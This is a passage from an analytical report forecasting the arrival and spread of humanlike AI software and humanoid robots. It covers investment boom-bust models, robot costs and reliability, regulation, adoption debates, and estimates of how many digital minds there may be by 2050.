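Investment adds to supply. Supply meets demand, and the resulting sales, αxy, attract more investment. The constant α, which is unrelated to the α in the research equation, sets how strongly sales use up demand and attract investment. Supply and investment shrink on their own at rates h and c, while unmet demand recovers towards a ceiling, u.

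With Roman and Bertolotti's parameters, the market settles down when α is between 0.001 and 0.005. Above 0.005, the market cycles repeatedly. Investors respond to past sales, so supply keeps growing after it has used up most of the demand. Sales then drop, investment dries up, supply shrinks and demand slowly recovers.

The full model links ten technologies, each related to about five others. Growth in one raises the ceiling on demand for its neighbours, much as better chips raise demand for software. Erratic booms and busts now appear even at an α of 0.001. The rising ceiling may explain this, since in the equations for a single product, the value of α at which cycles begin is inversely proportional to the ceiling. A fivefold rise in the ceiling would lower that value from 0.005 to 0.001. Because the ceiling only ever rises, demand recovers quickly after each bust and attracts more money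 than before. The booms and busts tend to grow until demand collapses to zero.

Nobody has rigorously tested the model against data. Roman and Bertolotti chose the parameters to illustrate its typical behaviour and did not fit them to any market. They compared its curves by eye with trends in chips and language models and with 6.1 million sales of non-fungible tokens, digital certificates of ownership that boomed and crashed around 2021. The token sales resemble the model's booms and busts, but many other models would produce similar patterns. The model also gives no calendar dates, and Roman and Bertolotti say only that a new AI winter is plausible but not inevitable. Their work is a reason to include a funding collapse among the scenarios, but it doesn't estimate the probability of one.

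They advise slowing investment, sharing knowledge more widely and increasing public research funding during downturns. The advice to share knowledge is a little awkward, since faster diffusion between technologies is one of the two causes of busts in their model. They reply that open standards help if the standards spread connections evenly across many technologies, because a network that depends on a few hubs becomes unstable sooner.

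How long a winter delays arrival depends on whether research later returns to its old growth path or resumes growing from where it stopped. If research effort grows by 11 percent a year, as Davidson estimated for AI, ten years of work that ended forty years ago would make up about 1 percent of the effort to date, or five weeks' work at today's level. If researchers had done nothing in those ten years and then returned to the old growth path, they would now be about five weeks behind. But if students had stayed away and growth had resumed from where it stopped, the field would be ten years behind. The same reasoning applies to a future winter. In the worked example, halving spending for good delays arrival by one year and cutting it by 90 percent delays it by 3.3 years, provided that efficiency keeps doubling.

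Developers can also slow the work deliberately, and in 2026 some paused training for safety reasons. The delay depends on what stops. In the worked example, halting all research and efficiency gains for six months postpones arrival by six months. If spending stops growing for six months but efficiency keeps improving, the delay is 3.7 months. The delay is shorter still if competitors carry on, or if the company keeps buying chips during the pause and uses them afterwards. A pause of a few weeks at one company therefore hardly affects a forecast in years. A long pause across the whole industry would matter much more, especially if investors took it as a sign that returns would come later than they had hoped.

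### What the money is for

More funding for robotics does not bring humanlike machines closer if the money goes to robots that don't need a human shape, such as military drones and warehouse carts. In 2025, by F-Prime's count, companies that build robots for particular industries raised $11.9 billion, almost twice as much as companies working on humanoids and robot foundation models. Defence robotics alone raised $6.3 billion, up from about $1 billion in 2023, because of government demand.

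Even home robots may not need a humanlike body. Lichtenberg quotes Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot maker iRobot and expects successful robots to have wheels and not look human. If investors came to agree with him, spending on robots could keep rising while the date for humanoids moved further away.

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that developers should aim less at imitating people. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation, he distinguishes automation, in which machines copy what workers do, from augmentation, in which machines help people do things they could not do before. Automation can replace workers, which lowers their wages and bargaining power. Wealth and political influence then shift to the people who control the machines, and everyone else is trapped because they lose the means to change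 the arrangement. Augmentation keeps people indispensable, and Brynjolfsson thinks it also creates more value, because the things people can't do far outnumber the things they can.

Brynjolfsson believes that current incentives favour imitating humans too strongly. Researchers like human performance as a target because it is easy to recognise. Managers find it simpler to replace a worker in an existing process than to invent a new one, and the American tax system taxes labour more heavily than capital. He wants to correct this imbalance without ending automation. If funders followed his advice, humanlike machines would probably arrive later, even if total spending on AI stayed the same.

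The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb have replied that automating one person's work often augments another's. Navigation software automated a skill that professional taxi drivers had spent years acquiring, which allowed many people without that skill to drive for a living. If they are right, knowing that a machine imitates a human ability does little to help predict whether workers as a whole will gain or lose from it, and funders have less reason to avoid imitation. Labour shortages also weaken the argument for augmentation, because a robot in a job that nobody wants doesn't displace anyone. Bank of America's analysts expect demand for humanoids to come largely from ageing workforces and jobs that employers struggle to fill.

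Funders also cannot easily keep humanlike abilities out of a general technology. OpenAI did not design its language model Astra to act in the physical world, but Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that the model can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robot arm. Robot bodies have also benefited from other industries' spending. Makers of consumer drones created a market for small, strong motors that also work in robot arms and fingers, and makers of electric cars did the same for batteries. Robotics budgets alone therefore understate the research that goes into humanoids.

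These spillovers matter most for an artificial human, which needs both a mind and a body. Suppose that each requires 1,000 times today's research input and that efficiency doubles every year in both fields. If spending on software triples every year while spending on robots stays flat, the mind is ready in 3.9 years but the body takes 10, and more money for software alone does not shorten the wait. If spillovers from drones, cars and language models made efficiency for bodies triple each year instead of doubling, the wait would fall to 6.3 years without any increase in spending on robots.

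## How cost, reliability, rules and acceptance change the forecast

Research funding can bring forward the date when a humanlike machine first works. After that, its spread depends on its price, how often it fails, what the law permits and whether people want it around. Some of these factors delay the start of adoption, while others slow it or lower the level it eventually reaches.

The earlier Bass curve with 200 million eventual buyers shows why the difference matters. In the table, one condition changes at a time, and time is counted from the year the product would otherwise have gone on sale.

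| Change | Years to 100 million buyers | Years to 180 million buyers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 | 11.8 |
| Launch three years late | 9.6 | 14.8 |
| Imitation half as strong | 9.6 | 19.1 |
| A quarter fewer eventual buyers | 8.2 | never |
| Half as many eventual buyers | never | never |

A late launch and weak imitation each delay the 100 million mark by three years, but weak imitation delays the 180 million mark by more than seven. So a forecaster who knows only that regulation or public distrust will cause delays can't tell how far the later dates will move.

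### What an hour of robot work costs

If a humanoid costs $35,000, works 2,000 hours a year and lasts three years, each hour of its work costs about $5.80 ($35,000/6,000), before repairs, electricity and supervision. If the robot does only a third as much in an hour as a human worker, an employer needs three robot-hours to replace one human hour, at a cost of $17.50. The table shows the cost for different robot lifetimes and outputs.

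| Robot lasts | A third of a worker's output | Two thirds | Equal output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $52.50 | $26.25 | $17.50 |
| 3 years | $17.50 | $8.75 | $5.83 |
| 5 years | $10.50 | $5.25 | $3.50 |

A robot that wears out after one year costs as much per hour as one that lasts three years and has three times the price. An advertised price is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long the robot lasts in daily use, and a model that went on sale last year hasn't been in use long enough for anyone to measure a five-year lifetime.

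Supervision can cancel the saving. If a worker costs the employer $20 an hour, the robot in the middle row with a third of a worker's output saves $2.50 for each hour of work it replaces. If one person on the same pay watches ten such robots, supervision adds $2 to each robot-hour, or $6 to each hour of replaced work, which brings the total cost of that hour to $23.50. The employer breaks even only when one person can watch 24 robots. If a person steers each robot full time, each hour of replaced work costs $77.50.

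Prices usually fall as production grows. In their forecast for automated cars, Duboz and colleagues assume that each doubling of production cuts costs by 20 percent. At that rate, halving the cost of a humanoid would take a nearly ninefold increase in production, or 4.3 years if production doubles every 1.4 years. However, production grows only if people buy the expensive early models. Duboz and colleagues also assume that the cost stops falling at 30 percent of its level when the technology reached a tenth of the market. A high price therefore mainly slows adoption, but if the price stops falling too soon, it also lowers the final level of adoption.

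### Reliability and the cost of mistakes

A robot that works at a third of human speed is merely slow, whereas one that breaks things can cost more than it earns. Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, give a formula for the value of letting an AI agent attempt a task. With their separate terms for time and effort combined into one running cost, c, it becomes

value per attempt = Rv − (1 − R)C − c

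Here R is the chance of success, v the value of a success and C the damage from a failure. The paper tests its wider theory of adoption largely on synthetic data, but this formula is a standard expected-value calculation.

If a worker paid $20 an hour completes ten tasks an hour, each task is worth $2. The robot attempts a third as many tasks per hour, so it costs $1.75 per attempt to run if it lasts three years and $1.05 if it lasts five. The robot breaks even at the failure rate that brings its net value per attempt to zero, and loses money at any higher rate.

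| Damage from one failure | Robot lasts three years | Robot lasts five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| $2 | 6.3% | 23.8% |
| $20 | 1.1% | 4.3% |
| $200 | 0.12% | 0.47% |

Humanoids will probably spread first through tasks where mistakes do little damage. A clumsy robot could fold laundry at a profit long before it could safely carry crockery, because a dropped towel doesn't break. In Alpay and Alpay's model, the upper limit on adoption is the share of tasks for which an attempt is worth more than it costs, so better reliability raises that limit and brings forward the first sales.

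For software, the delay due to reliability can be estimated roughly. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found that leading AI systems in 2025 could complete software tasks of about 2.5 hours at a 50 percent success rate, but only 20 to 30 minutes at 80 percent. Requiring the higher rate cut the length by a factor of 5 to 7.5. If task length doubles every seven months, as the report estimates, systems reach 80 percent success on a given task about 16 to 20 months after they reach 50 percent. If it doubles every four months, the delay is 9 to 12 months. Systems have since moved on to much longer tasks, so these estimates assume that the ratio between the two lengths has stayed the same. An 80 percent success rate would also be far too low for a robot whose failures cost $20 each.

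A firm that cannot check a system's work has little use for it, even if the system is reliable. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) reports on interviews about AI agents at twelve companies. At four of them, agents could do more in experiments than the company used them for in production, which the study attributes to the difficulty of verifying the agents' work. Most of the companies were large, and the recruitment favoured people who already knew about AI, so the gap may well be wider elsewhere.

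### The precedent of automated cars

Automated cars show how long a machine can take to spread after it works in public. In the forecasts that Duboz and colleagues collected, optimists expected highly automated (Level 4) cars to be available by 2025 and fully automated ones by the mid-2030s, while sceptics did not expect full automation before 2050. Companies and investors tended to be more optimistic than policymakers and researchers.

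The demonstrations came fairly close to the optimistic dates. Robotaxis have had permits to carry passengers in several American cities since 2022, and China later allowed them for particular trips, such as rides to the airport. Level 4 could generously be called "available" by 2025. Deployment is much further behind. F-Prime considers Waymo still the exception among Western companies, and experts cited by Bengio and colleagues expect cultural resistance, missing infrastructure and opposition from regulators to keep deployment limited in 2030.

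Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University give another reason in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The program AlphaZero needed only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars also improve through repetition, since better software lets them drive in harder conditions, which produces better data for improving the software again. But each round has to be safe enough for public roads, and the process has taken more than two decades.

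Humanoids in homes would have the same problem, because a robot that learns by trial and error can injure people in the home. Homes are also less standardised than roads, and a household robot has to do many jobs, while a car only has to drive. In a fenced-off part of a warehouse, a humanoid can fall over without hurting anyone, so developers can let it practise more freely. The car therefore seems a better precedent for household humanoids than for industrial ones, which may spread sooner.

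### Approval before and after launch

Permission to sell a machine may not include permission to use it. In 2022 the European Union adopted rules for approving fully automated driving systems for sale. National traffic law still determines where such vehicles may operate, and when Duboz and colleagues wrote, only Germany and France allowed them to provide transport services. A humanoid care assistant could similarly need one approval for the machine and another for its work with patients.

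The slow scenario for Level 4 cars combines fragmented laws with low investment and public distrust, while the fast one combines supportive laws with subsidies and growing trust. The cars launch ten years later in the slow scenario, but the comparison doesn't show how much of that delay better laws alone would remove.

According to Bengio and colleagues, diagnostic AI that matches doctors in research settings often needs another three to five years for approval, integration into clinics and training of physicians. Adding the same delay to the launch date would be a reasonable first guess for humanoids in hospitals, though a machine that lifts patients might take longer than one that reads scans.

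Some of these delays expose faults that developers missed. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It appeared accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in Epic's tests it relied partly on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

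Regulators can also restrict a product after people have started using it. China's rules on humanlike AI interaction services took effect in July 2026. That month the South China Morning Post reported, in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*, that the two companies were withdrawing custom agents with humanlike personas. Standard adoption curves only rise, so a forecaster has to model withdrawals separately. Restrictions on humanlike personas could sharply reduce the number of virtual friends, which score highly on Shiller's scale, without slowing research on the AI models behind them.

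### Reorganising work

Firms can take decades to reorganise around a new machine. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David, who found that electricity hardly raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, and they then had to change how they hired, trained and managed workers.

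Humanoids could avoid part of this delay. The usual reason for giving a robot a human body is that it can use the doors, stairs and tools that people already use, so the owner doesn't have to rebuild the workplace. But a factory would still have to decide who supervises the robots, who repairs them and how people work safely beside them. If a humanoid needs as much reorganisation as a wheeled robot, it loses much of its advantage, and the wheeled robot is probably cheaper.

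Small firms are likely to reorganise last. Bengio and colleagues report that small and medium-sized enterprises employ 60 percent of the world's workers and often lack the expertise, computing infrastructure and money to integrate AI. Sales of humanoids could therefore slow once large firms have bought what they need. Forecasters could mistake this slowdown for the limit of demand, but sales could rise again when small firms can rent robots that come with support.

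Even a technology that is adopted eagerly may not replace many people. About nine years before Prospect magazine wrote about his prediction, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. The Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55 percent more radiologists than when he said it. One hospital isn't enough to establish how AI affects employment, but the example is a reason not to estimate the number of humanlike machines from the number of jobs they could in theory do.

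Labour shortages, by contrast, favour adoption. If the cost of a worker in the earlier example rises from $20 to $25 an hour, each task is worth $2.50 and the robot's margin per successful attempt triples, from 25 to 75 cents. With $20 of damage per failure, the tolerable failure rate rises from 1.1 to 3.3 percent. Employers who cannot find staff may therefore buy humanoids earlier and accept less reliable ones. A shortage can also raise the ceiling on adoption by making robots worthwhile in jobs where human labour used to be cheap.

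### Acceptance and the uncanny valley

*Robots Are Coming — But Not Everywhere*, from MIT Sloan Management Review, expects demand for humanoids to depend on how people respond to them, which nobody can predict. The best-known idea about that response is the uncanny valley, which the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970. He suggested that people like robots more as robots become more humanlike, until a robot looks almost, but not quite, human. People then find it eerie and like it much less. Their liking recovers only when the robot is nearly indistinguishable from a person. Mori also thought movement makes the effect stronger.

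Mori proposed the uncanny valley as a conjecture, without measuring it. People who dislike an almost-human face at first sight may stop minding it after living with the robot for a few months. Manufacturers can also avoid the problem by giving a robot a plain mechanical head, and it would still count as a humanoid under Zaccone and colleagues' rule. The uncanny valley is therefore a weak reason to forecast a later date for parity. It matters more for an artificial human, because a developer who wants a fully humanlike body has to cross the valley.

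Experience with simpler machines may build trust. Experts told Duboz and colleagues that they expected partly automated cars to stay on the market, in part because these cars introduce drivers to automation at an affordable price. News of bad experiences can also spread, which the Bass model doesn't account for. An accident that injures a child could make people who haven't yet bought a robot more hesitant, even if the robot wasn't at fault. This distrust slows adoption and, if it lasts, reduces the number of people who ever buy one.

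### Electricity

Energy is the least pressing of these conditions for the next few years. Bengio and colleagues expect the largest AI training runs of 2030 to need 4 to 16 gigawatts. They judge that the United States is building enough capacity for runs of around 10 gigawatts, so an energy shortage will probably not stop computing growth before the end of the decade. The median forecast in an expert survey they cite was that AI would use 7.4 percent of American electricity by the end of 2030.

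Robot bodies would need power too. Assuming a humanoid draws 500 watts and electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, an hour of work would use 10 cents of electricity, which adds little to the machine's $5.80 cost. A billion such robots working 2,000 hours a year would draw 114 gigawatts on average, more than eleven times as much as a 10-gigawatt training run. Electricity is therefore unlikely to delay the first household humanoids but could limit how many the world can run.

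### Whether capable AI could remove the barriers

Some forecasters think sufficiently capable AI would overcome most of these delays by itself. Whether they are right makes a large difference to the dates. Suppose humanlike AI arrives in 2032, close to the Metaculus date for the first general AI system. Nearly half of American workers would be using it by 2036 if it spread as quickly as generative AI has since ChatGPT, but not until around 2048 if it spread as the personal computer did after the first mass-market machines.

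Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to take decades. They divide the process into three stages, which are the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit. Counts of users can overstate adoption, as the surveys of workers showed. In August 2024, generative AI assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of American working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor think that generative AI may even have spread more slowly than the personal computer, after accounting for hours of use and the computer's higher cost.

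*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later essay, adds that this argument doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. Even an AI system that could improve its own design would face external obstacles, such as laws, habits and institutions that resist reform. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

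The AI Futures Project disputes this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expects AI to begin improving itself within 2 to 10 years and to become so capable that today's estimates of its limits no longer apply. Sarma and colleagues explain that such systems might spread faster because they could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems that hold up their own deployment, while commercial and military competition would push organisations to adopt them. A firm can usually take on a new employee without redesigning its business, and perhaps it could do the same with a sufficiently humanlike AI system.

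This argument is strongest where the obstacle is a lack of skilled labour. AI could write the software that connects it to a firm's records, or prepare the documents a regulator requires. But it can't complete a two-year safety trial in a month, and parliament still decides whether to allow its use. It also can't drive a million test kilometres without cars, though good simulations might reduce the distance required.

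Sarma and colleagues cite Tom Davidson's model of AI "takeoff" in support of rapid diffusion, but the model mostly concerns AI's capabilities rather than its spread. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Davidson estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from using the AI and could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised this.

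Davidson's best guess is that the second kind of AI takes 10,000 times as much effective computing power to train as the first, after adjusting for better algorithms. If effective computing power grows about threefold a year, crossing this gap takes eight years. A fuller model with more bottlenecks gives 12 years, and letting AI speed up research and investment shortens this to five. When he runs the model many times with different plausible assumptions, the median is about three years.

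That is a forecast of what AI could do. Davidson lists the lag between developing and deploying AI among the things his model leaves out. When he adjusted the results by hand for this and other omissions, his median takeoff stayed at three years, but he gave a one-in-ten chance that takeoff would last more than 20 years. In the model, the one-in-ten figure was 12.5 years. Someone can accept the model and still agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that hospitals, small firms and households will adopt AI slowly.

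The evidence so far fits both views. Sarma and colleagues point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, which a slow-spreading technology would not do. They also cite a trial by the research organisation METR in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they used the AI tools of early 2025, but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. Danish labour market data showed hardly any effect of AI up to early 2024, but electricity also had little measurable effect at first.

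*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes another ambiguous case. For almost a year after AI companies released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, hardly anyone used them. Use rose dramatically once OpenAI's GPT-5 began choosing the right model automatically. Habits had delayed the use of a better product, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but a software change then removed that obstacle almost at once.

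Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which members of both camps wrote together, contrasts the view that AI will radically transform the world within a decade with the view that growth will be gradual, year on year. Both sides expect more sign-ups and higher test scores, so these won't settle the dispute. A better test is to track how long one sector takes to get from a successful trial to routine use as AI improves. If diagnostic AI still takes three to five years to get from the laboratory to the clinic in 2030, despite far better models, institutions are probably limiting the speed of adoption. If the delay falls to one year without a change in the law, AI is probably helping to shorten it. Evidence that small firms with no specialist staff were starting to catch up with large ones would also favour the faster view.

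To forecast the spread of humanoids, it would help to know how many robots one person can supervise and how long robotaxi companies take to open in each new city. Even clear evidence that AI software spreads rapidly would not fully settle how fast robots will spread. Bengio and colleagues include four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In the fastest, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work, but robots still largely lag behind people at physical tasks unless they were developed for the specific job.

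## Forecasts of how many humanlike software systems there will be

Developers can copy a program without building a factory, so humanlike software could become numerous much sooner than humanlike robots. Shiller estimates the number of humanlike software systems up to 2050, both from the number that people and firms might want and from the number that the world's AI chips could run. In their survey, Caviola and Saad ask when the first system with experiences of its own will exist and how quickly others will follow.

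### From a use to a number

Shiller lists 17 possible uses in three groups. The companions include virtual friends, tutors and robot pets, and the workers include virtual assistants, employees and researchers. The last group, which he calls actors, includes characters in games and "simulants", which live in simulated worlds for people to watch or study. A system counts only if it shows several of his five traits, such as lasting goals and a stable personality. For each use he estimates

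number of minds = possible customers × adoption share × units per customer × share of units that qualify as minds

The adoption share starts low in the launch year and grows by a fixed percentage each year up to a ceiling. Because none of these values is known, Shiller gives each one a range. A computer then runs the calculation many times, drawing new values from the ranges each time, to produce a spread of results.

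Shiller starts each forecast from the number of possible customers, who differ by use. They are companies with white-collar workers for virtual employees, parents of young children for robot nannies, and people near death for posthumous avatars, which imitate a dead person. His appendix uses robot pets as its example, and his published code contains the settings for the other uses.

| Setting for robot pets | Range |
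|---|---|
| Launch | Around 2028 to 2032 in half of the runs, never in the other half |
| Possible customers | 5 to 25% of the world's pet owners, growing about 4% a year |
| Adoption share at launch | 0.25 to 2% |
| Yearly growth of that share | −10 to 150% |
| Ceiling | 10 to 30% |
| Robots per owner | 1.2 on average |

All robot pets count as minds in this example. The settings can't exactly match those behind Shiller's published results. If half of the runs never produce a robot pet, the median should be close to zero in every year, but he gives a median of 104 million for 2050.

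The spread of past technologies has only a small influence on these settings. Shiller mentions that smartphones took about ten years after the iPhone to saturate their market, and that Tamagotchis and similar virtual pets sold hundreds of millions of units, but he does not fit the growth rate to either record. The range of −10 to 150 percent covers nearly everything from a product that fades away to one that more than doubles its share every year.

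### A different adoption rate

A simplified version of the robot pet example shows how much the growth rate matters. In this version, robot pets launch in 2030, 150 million people might want one, and 0.7 percent of them buy at once. The number of possible customers grows by 4 percent a year, and each buyer owns 1.2 robots. The two growth rates compared are 70 percent, the middle of Shiller's range, and 12 percent, the average rate at which the share of American households with a computer grew between 1984 and 1998.

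| Yearly growth of adoption share | Ceiling | Robot pets in 2035 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 22 million | 53 million | 79 million |
| 35% | 20% | 7 million | 38 million | 79 million |
| 12% | 20% | 3 million | 6 million | 27 million |
| 70% | 10% | 22 million | 27 million | 39 million |

Halving the growth rate from 70 to 35 percent cuts the forecast number of robot pets by two thirds in 2035 but doesn't change it in 2050, because by then the adoption share has reached its ceiling either way. Halving the ceiling has its main effect in 2050. Better evidence on the speed of adoption would therefore mostly improve the forecast for the 2030s, while the 2050 figure depends more on how many people would ever want a robot pet. However, growth as slow as the home computer's would still reduce the number in 2050. That comparison may be too pessimistic, since computers were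 already in 8 percent of homes in 1984 and adoption shares usually grow fastest at the beginning.

### Millions by 2030, perhaps billions by 2050

Adding up all the uses gives Shiller's totals.

| Year | Sum of medians | Sum of means | Every use at its 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 265 million | 2.3 billion |
| 2035 | 253 million | 2.5 billion | 20 billion |
| 2040 | 561 million | 5.2 billion | 43 billion |
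| 2045 | 874 million | 8.0 billion | 63 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 12.1 billion | 91 billion |

The right-hand column is more extreme than it looks, because every use would have to do exceptionally well at the same time. That is unlikely unless something like general public enthusiasm helps them all. The sum of medians is probably too low as a middle estimate, because it leaves out any use that fails in more than half of the runs, however large that use becomes in the others.

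Virtual employees are the clearest case of this.

| Use | Median, 2035 | Median, 2050 | Mean, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual assistants | 204 million | 808 million | 1.4 billion |
| Virtual friends | 7 million | 170 million | 1.1 billion |
| Game and role-play characters | 28 million | 119 million | 2.5 billion |
| Robot pets | 0 | 104 million | 262 million |
| Virtual researchers | 0 | 0.4 million | 862 million |
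| Virtual employees | 0 | 0 | 1.3 billion |

Shiller has little doubt that AI will do office work, but thinks it probably won't need a personality or lasting goals to do it, since a collection of specialised programs might serve a company just as well. In most runs the number of virtual employees with minds is therefore zero, but in the rest it is so large that the mean exceeds a billion.

A single use accounts for about 80 percent of Shiller's median total for 2035. That use appears to be virtual assistants, but Shiller gives identical figures for virtual guides (tutors, coaches and therapists), and his totals are only large enough to include one of the two. One set of figures is probably a misprint. Whichever use it is, a forecaster who disagreed with Shiller about it would get a very different total for the mid-2030s.

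Robots make up less than 0.1 percent of the median total in 2035 and about 11 percent in 2050, mostly as pets. Shiller expects robots to remain a niche product for most of the next decade because of their limited abilities.

The ranking changes again if systems count for more when they run for longer. Shiller assumes that a virtual friend is active for six hours a week, because people don't spend much more time with friends. A virtual researcher runs all the time, and fast enough to do ten years of thinking in one calendar year. Multiplying the mean numbers for 2050 by hours of activity and by Shiller's mindedness scores (0.87 for friends and 0.36 for researchers) gives the researchers about 90 times the weight of the friends.

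### How many minds the chips could run

Shiller's other estimate is based on the supply of AI chips rather than on what people want. Nvidia, the leading maker, had announced sales of more than 3.5 million of its Blackwell chips. Shiller infers that the world was producing the equivalent of about 5 million Blackwells a year, which together could perform roughly 10²² arithmetic operations per second. He then projects the total computing power available in 2050 in five scenarios, assumes that some fraction of it goes to digital minds, and divides that fraction by the amount one mind needs.

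Shiller considers several values for the computing power one digital mind would need. Matching a human brain might take 10¹⁵ operations per second, according to an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Llama-2 7B, a small language model from Meta, needs only about 1.4 × 10¹² to process 100 tokens (short pieces of text) each second. Shiller thinks future systems will resemble language models more than brains, and that a well-built small model may be big enough. For the table, he assumes that digital minds get 0.01 percent of the world's AI computing power.

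| Scenario | Gain in computing per dollar | Growth in chip production | Minds in 2050, small model | Minds in 2050, human brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly conservative | none | none | 7 million | 10,000 |
| Rather conservative | 4 times | 3 times | 142 million | 199,000 |
| Moderate | 16 times | 10 times | 2.3 billion | 3 million |
| Rather optimistic | 64 times | 25 times | 28 billion | 40 million |
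| Highly optimistic | 512 times | 50 times | 222 billion | 311 million |

The moderate scenario implies that the world spends about $1 trillion a year on AI chips, and the highly optimistic one about $5 trillion, roughly what it now spends on all information technology. Electricity could also limit the number of systems. Shiller estimates that 1 percent of the world's current electricity would support about 10²³ operations per second with today's chips. The moderate scenario needs more than 300 times as many. If energy efficiency keeps improving by 40 percent a year, as he says it has been, closing that gap would take about 17 years.

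The share of computing power is the least certain input. Shiller considers shares from 0.001 to 10 percent and concedes that these limits are not particularly principled. The estimates for 2050 range from about 1,000 minds, using the lowest share, the brain and the most conservative scenario, to 222 trillion, using the highest share, the small model and the most optimistic scenario.

### Why the two estimates differ

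For 2030, the moderate scenario with the small model allows for 44 million minds, nine times the sum of medians from the demand estimate. For 2050, it allows for 2.3 billion, less than twice the demand estimate. The two estimates seem to support each other partly because of the assumptions chosen for the comparison. With a share of 0.1 percent instead of 0.01 percent, the chip estimate for 2050 would be 23 billion.

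The estimates also count different things. The demand estimate includes a virtual friend whether or not anyone is talking to it, while the chip estimate includes only minds running at the same moment. A friend that is active for six hours a week runs one hour in 28, so chips that can run 2.3 billion minds at once could support 65 billion virtual friends if people spread their conversations evenly through the week. The same chips could support only 230 million researchers who think at ten times human speed.

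Shiller concludes that computing power is unlikely to be the main limit on the number of virtual friends, and that people's interest, comfort and sense of needing one will matter more. That seems right if a small language model is enough for a mind. If a mind needs as much computing as a human brain, the moderate scenario could support only about 91 million virtual friends in 2050, well short of his median forecast of 170 million. Customers might then pay for a larger share of the world's chips, as Shiller expects, but the friends would also cost more, and fewer people would want one.

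The demand estimate depends far more on taste. If people like dealing with humanlike software, companies could give a personality even to products that don't need one. If people find it unpleasant or wrong, companies could make the same products deliberately bland. The record of earlier technologies and the supply of chips are little help in predicting which will happen.

### What experts expect

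Caviola and Saad surveyed their 67 respondents in February and March 2025. The group included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 people who work on AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. Four claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad recruited many of them through groups that already study digital minds, and they warn that people who find the subject plausible or important are probably overrepresented. The forecast dates may therefore be too early.

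The median respondent gave a 90 percent chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73 percent chance that someone will eventually create one. "Digital minds" here means systems with subjective experience and roughly a human's capacity for welfare.

| By the end of | Median probability of a first digital mind |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

A larger survey of AI researchers and members of the American public, by Dreksler, Caviola and others, also found a median date of 2050 for AI with subjective experience. The agreement between the surveys is weaker evidence than it seems, because the public gave the same date as the researchers. Perhaps nobody has much information on the question, and people chose 2050 because it is a round number that is neither very near nor very far.

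The 2050 date is well after the Metaculus forecasts for AGI, and 89 percent of Caviola and Saad's respondents thought a digital mind was unlikely to arrive before AGI. The date is late partly because the respondents allowed for the possibility that digital minds never arrive. Dividing each probability by the 73 percent chance of eventual creation gives a rough idea of the date if they do arrive. The adjusted probability reaches 50 percent when the original median reaches 36.5 percent, in about 2038. Doubt about whether digital minds will ever arrive therefore accounts for about 12 years of the wait until 2050.

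Caviola and Saad suggest that many respondents were confident that AGI would come soon and much less sure about digital minds. Someone who expects AGI around 2030 and thinks the first digital mind could arrive at any time this century will say that AGI probably comes first, even if they don't believe that experience requires general intelligence.

The respondents expected very fast growth after the first digital mind is created. If that mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, their median forecast was that all digital minds together would match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years. Growing that much from one system with the capacity of a single human would take 30 doublings, or one every two months. Most respondents doubted that systems with more than a thousand times human capacity would contribute much in the first ten years, so the growth would have to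 come largely from an increase in the number of systems.

Shiller's medians and Caviola and Saad's survey differ on what these systems will be for. Shiller's medians consist mostly of assistants, friends and game characters, all of which deal with people. The survey's median respondent expected only 10 percent of digital minds to be designed for social interaction, although about a third of respondents expected a majority. Shiller's means are closer to the survey because they include many employees and researchers. The two studies also define digital minds differently, and a friendly manner helps a system qualify under Shiller's definition but not under Caviola and Saad's.

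### What copying does to a diffusion curve

A doubling every two months would be absurd for a household appliance but not for software, because a company with a working system could start a million copies on the day of release, which would cover 20 of the 30 doublings at once. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin warn of a very rapid population explosion if developers have reasons to build conscious AI, because the software may be easy to copy. They quote Shulman and Bostrom, who write that the number of digital minds could soon grow exponentially or faster until something else limits it. Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ* makes the same point about simulations of particular people, and adds that they could run at different speeds.

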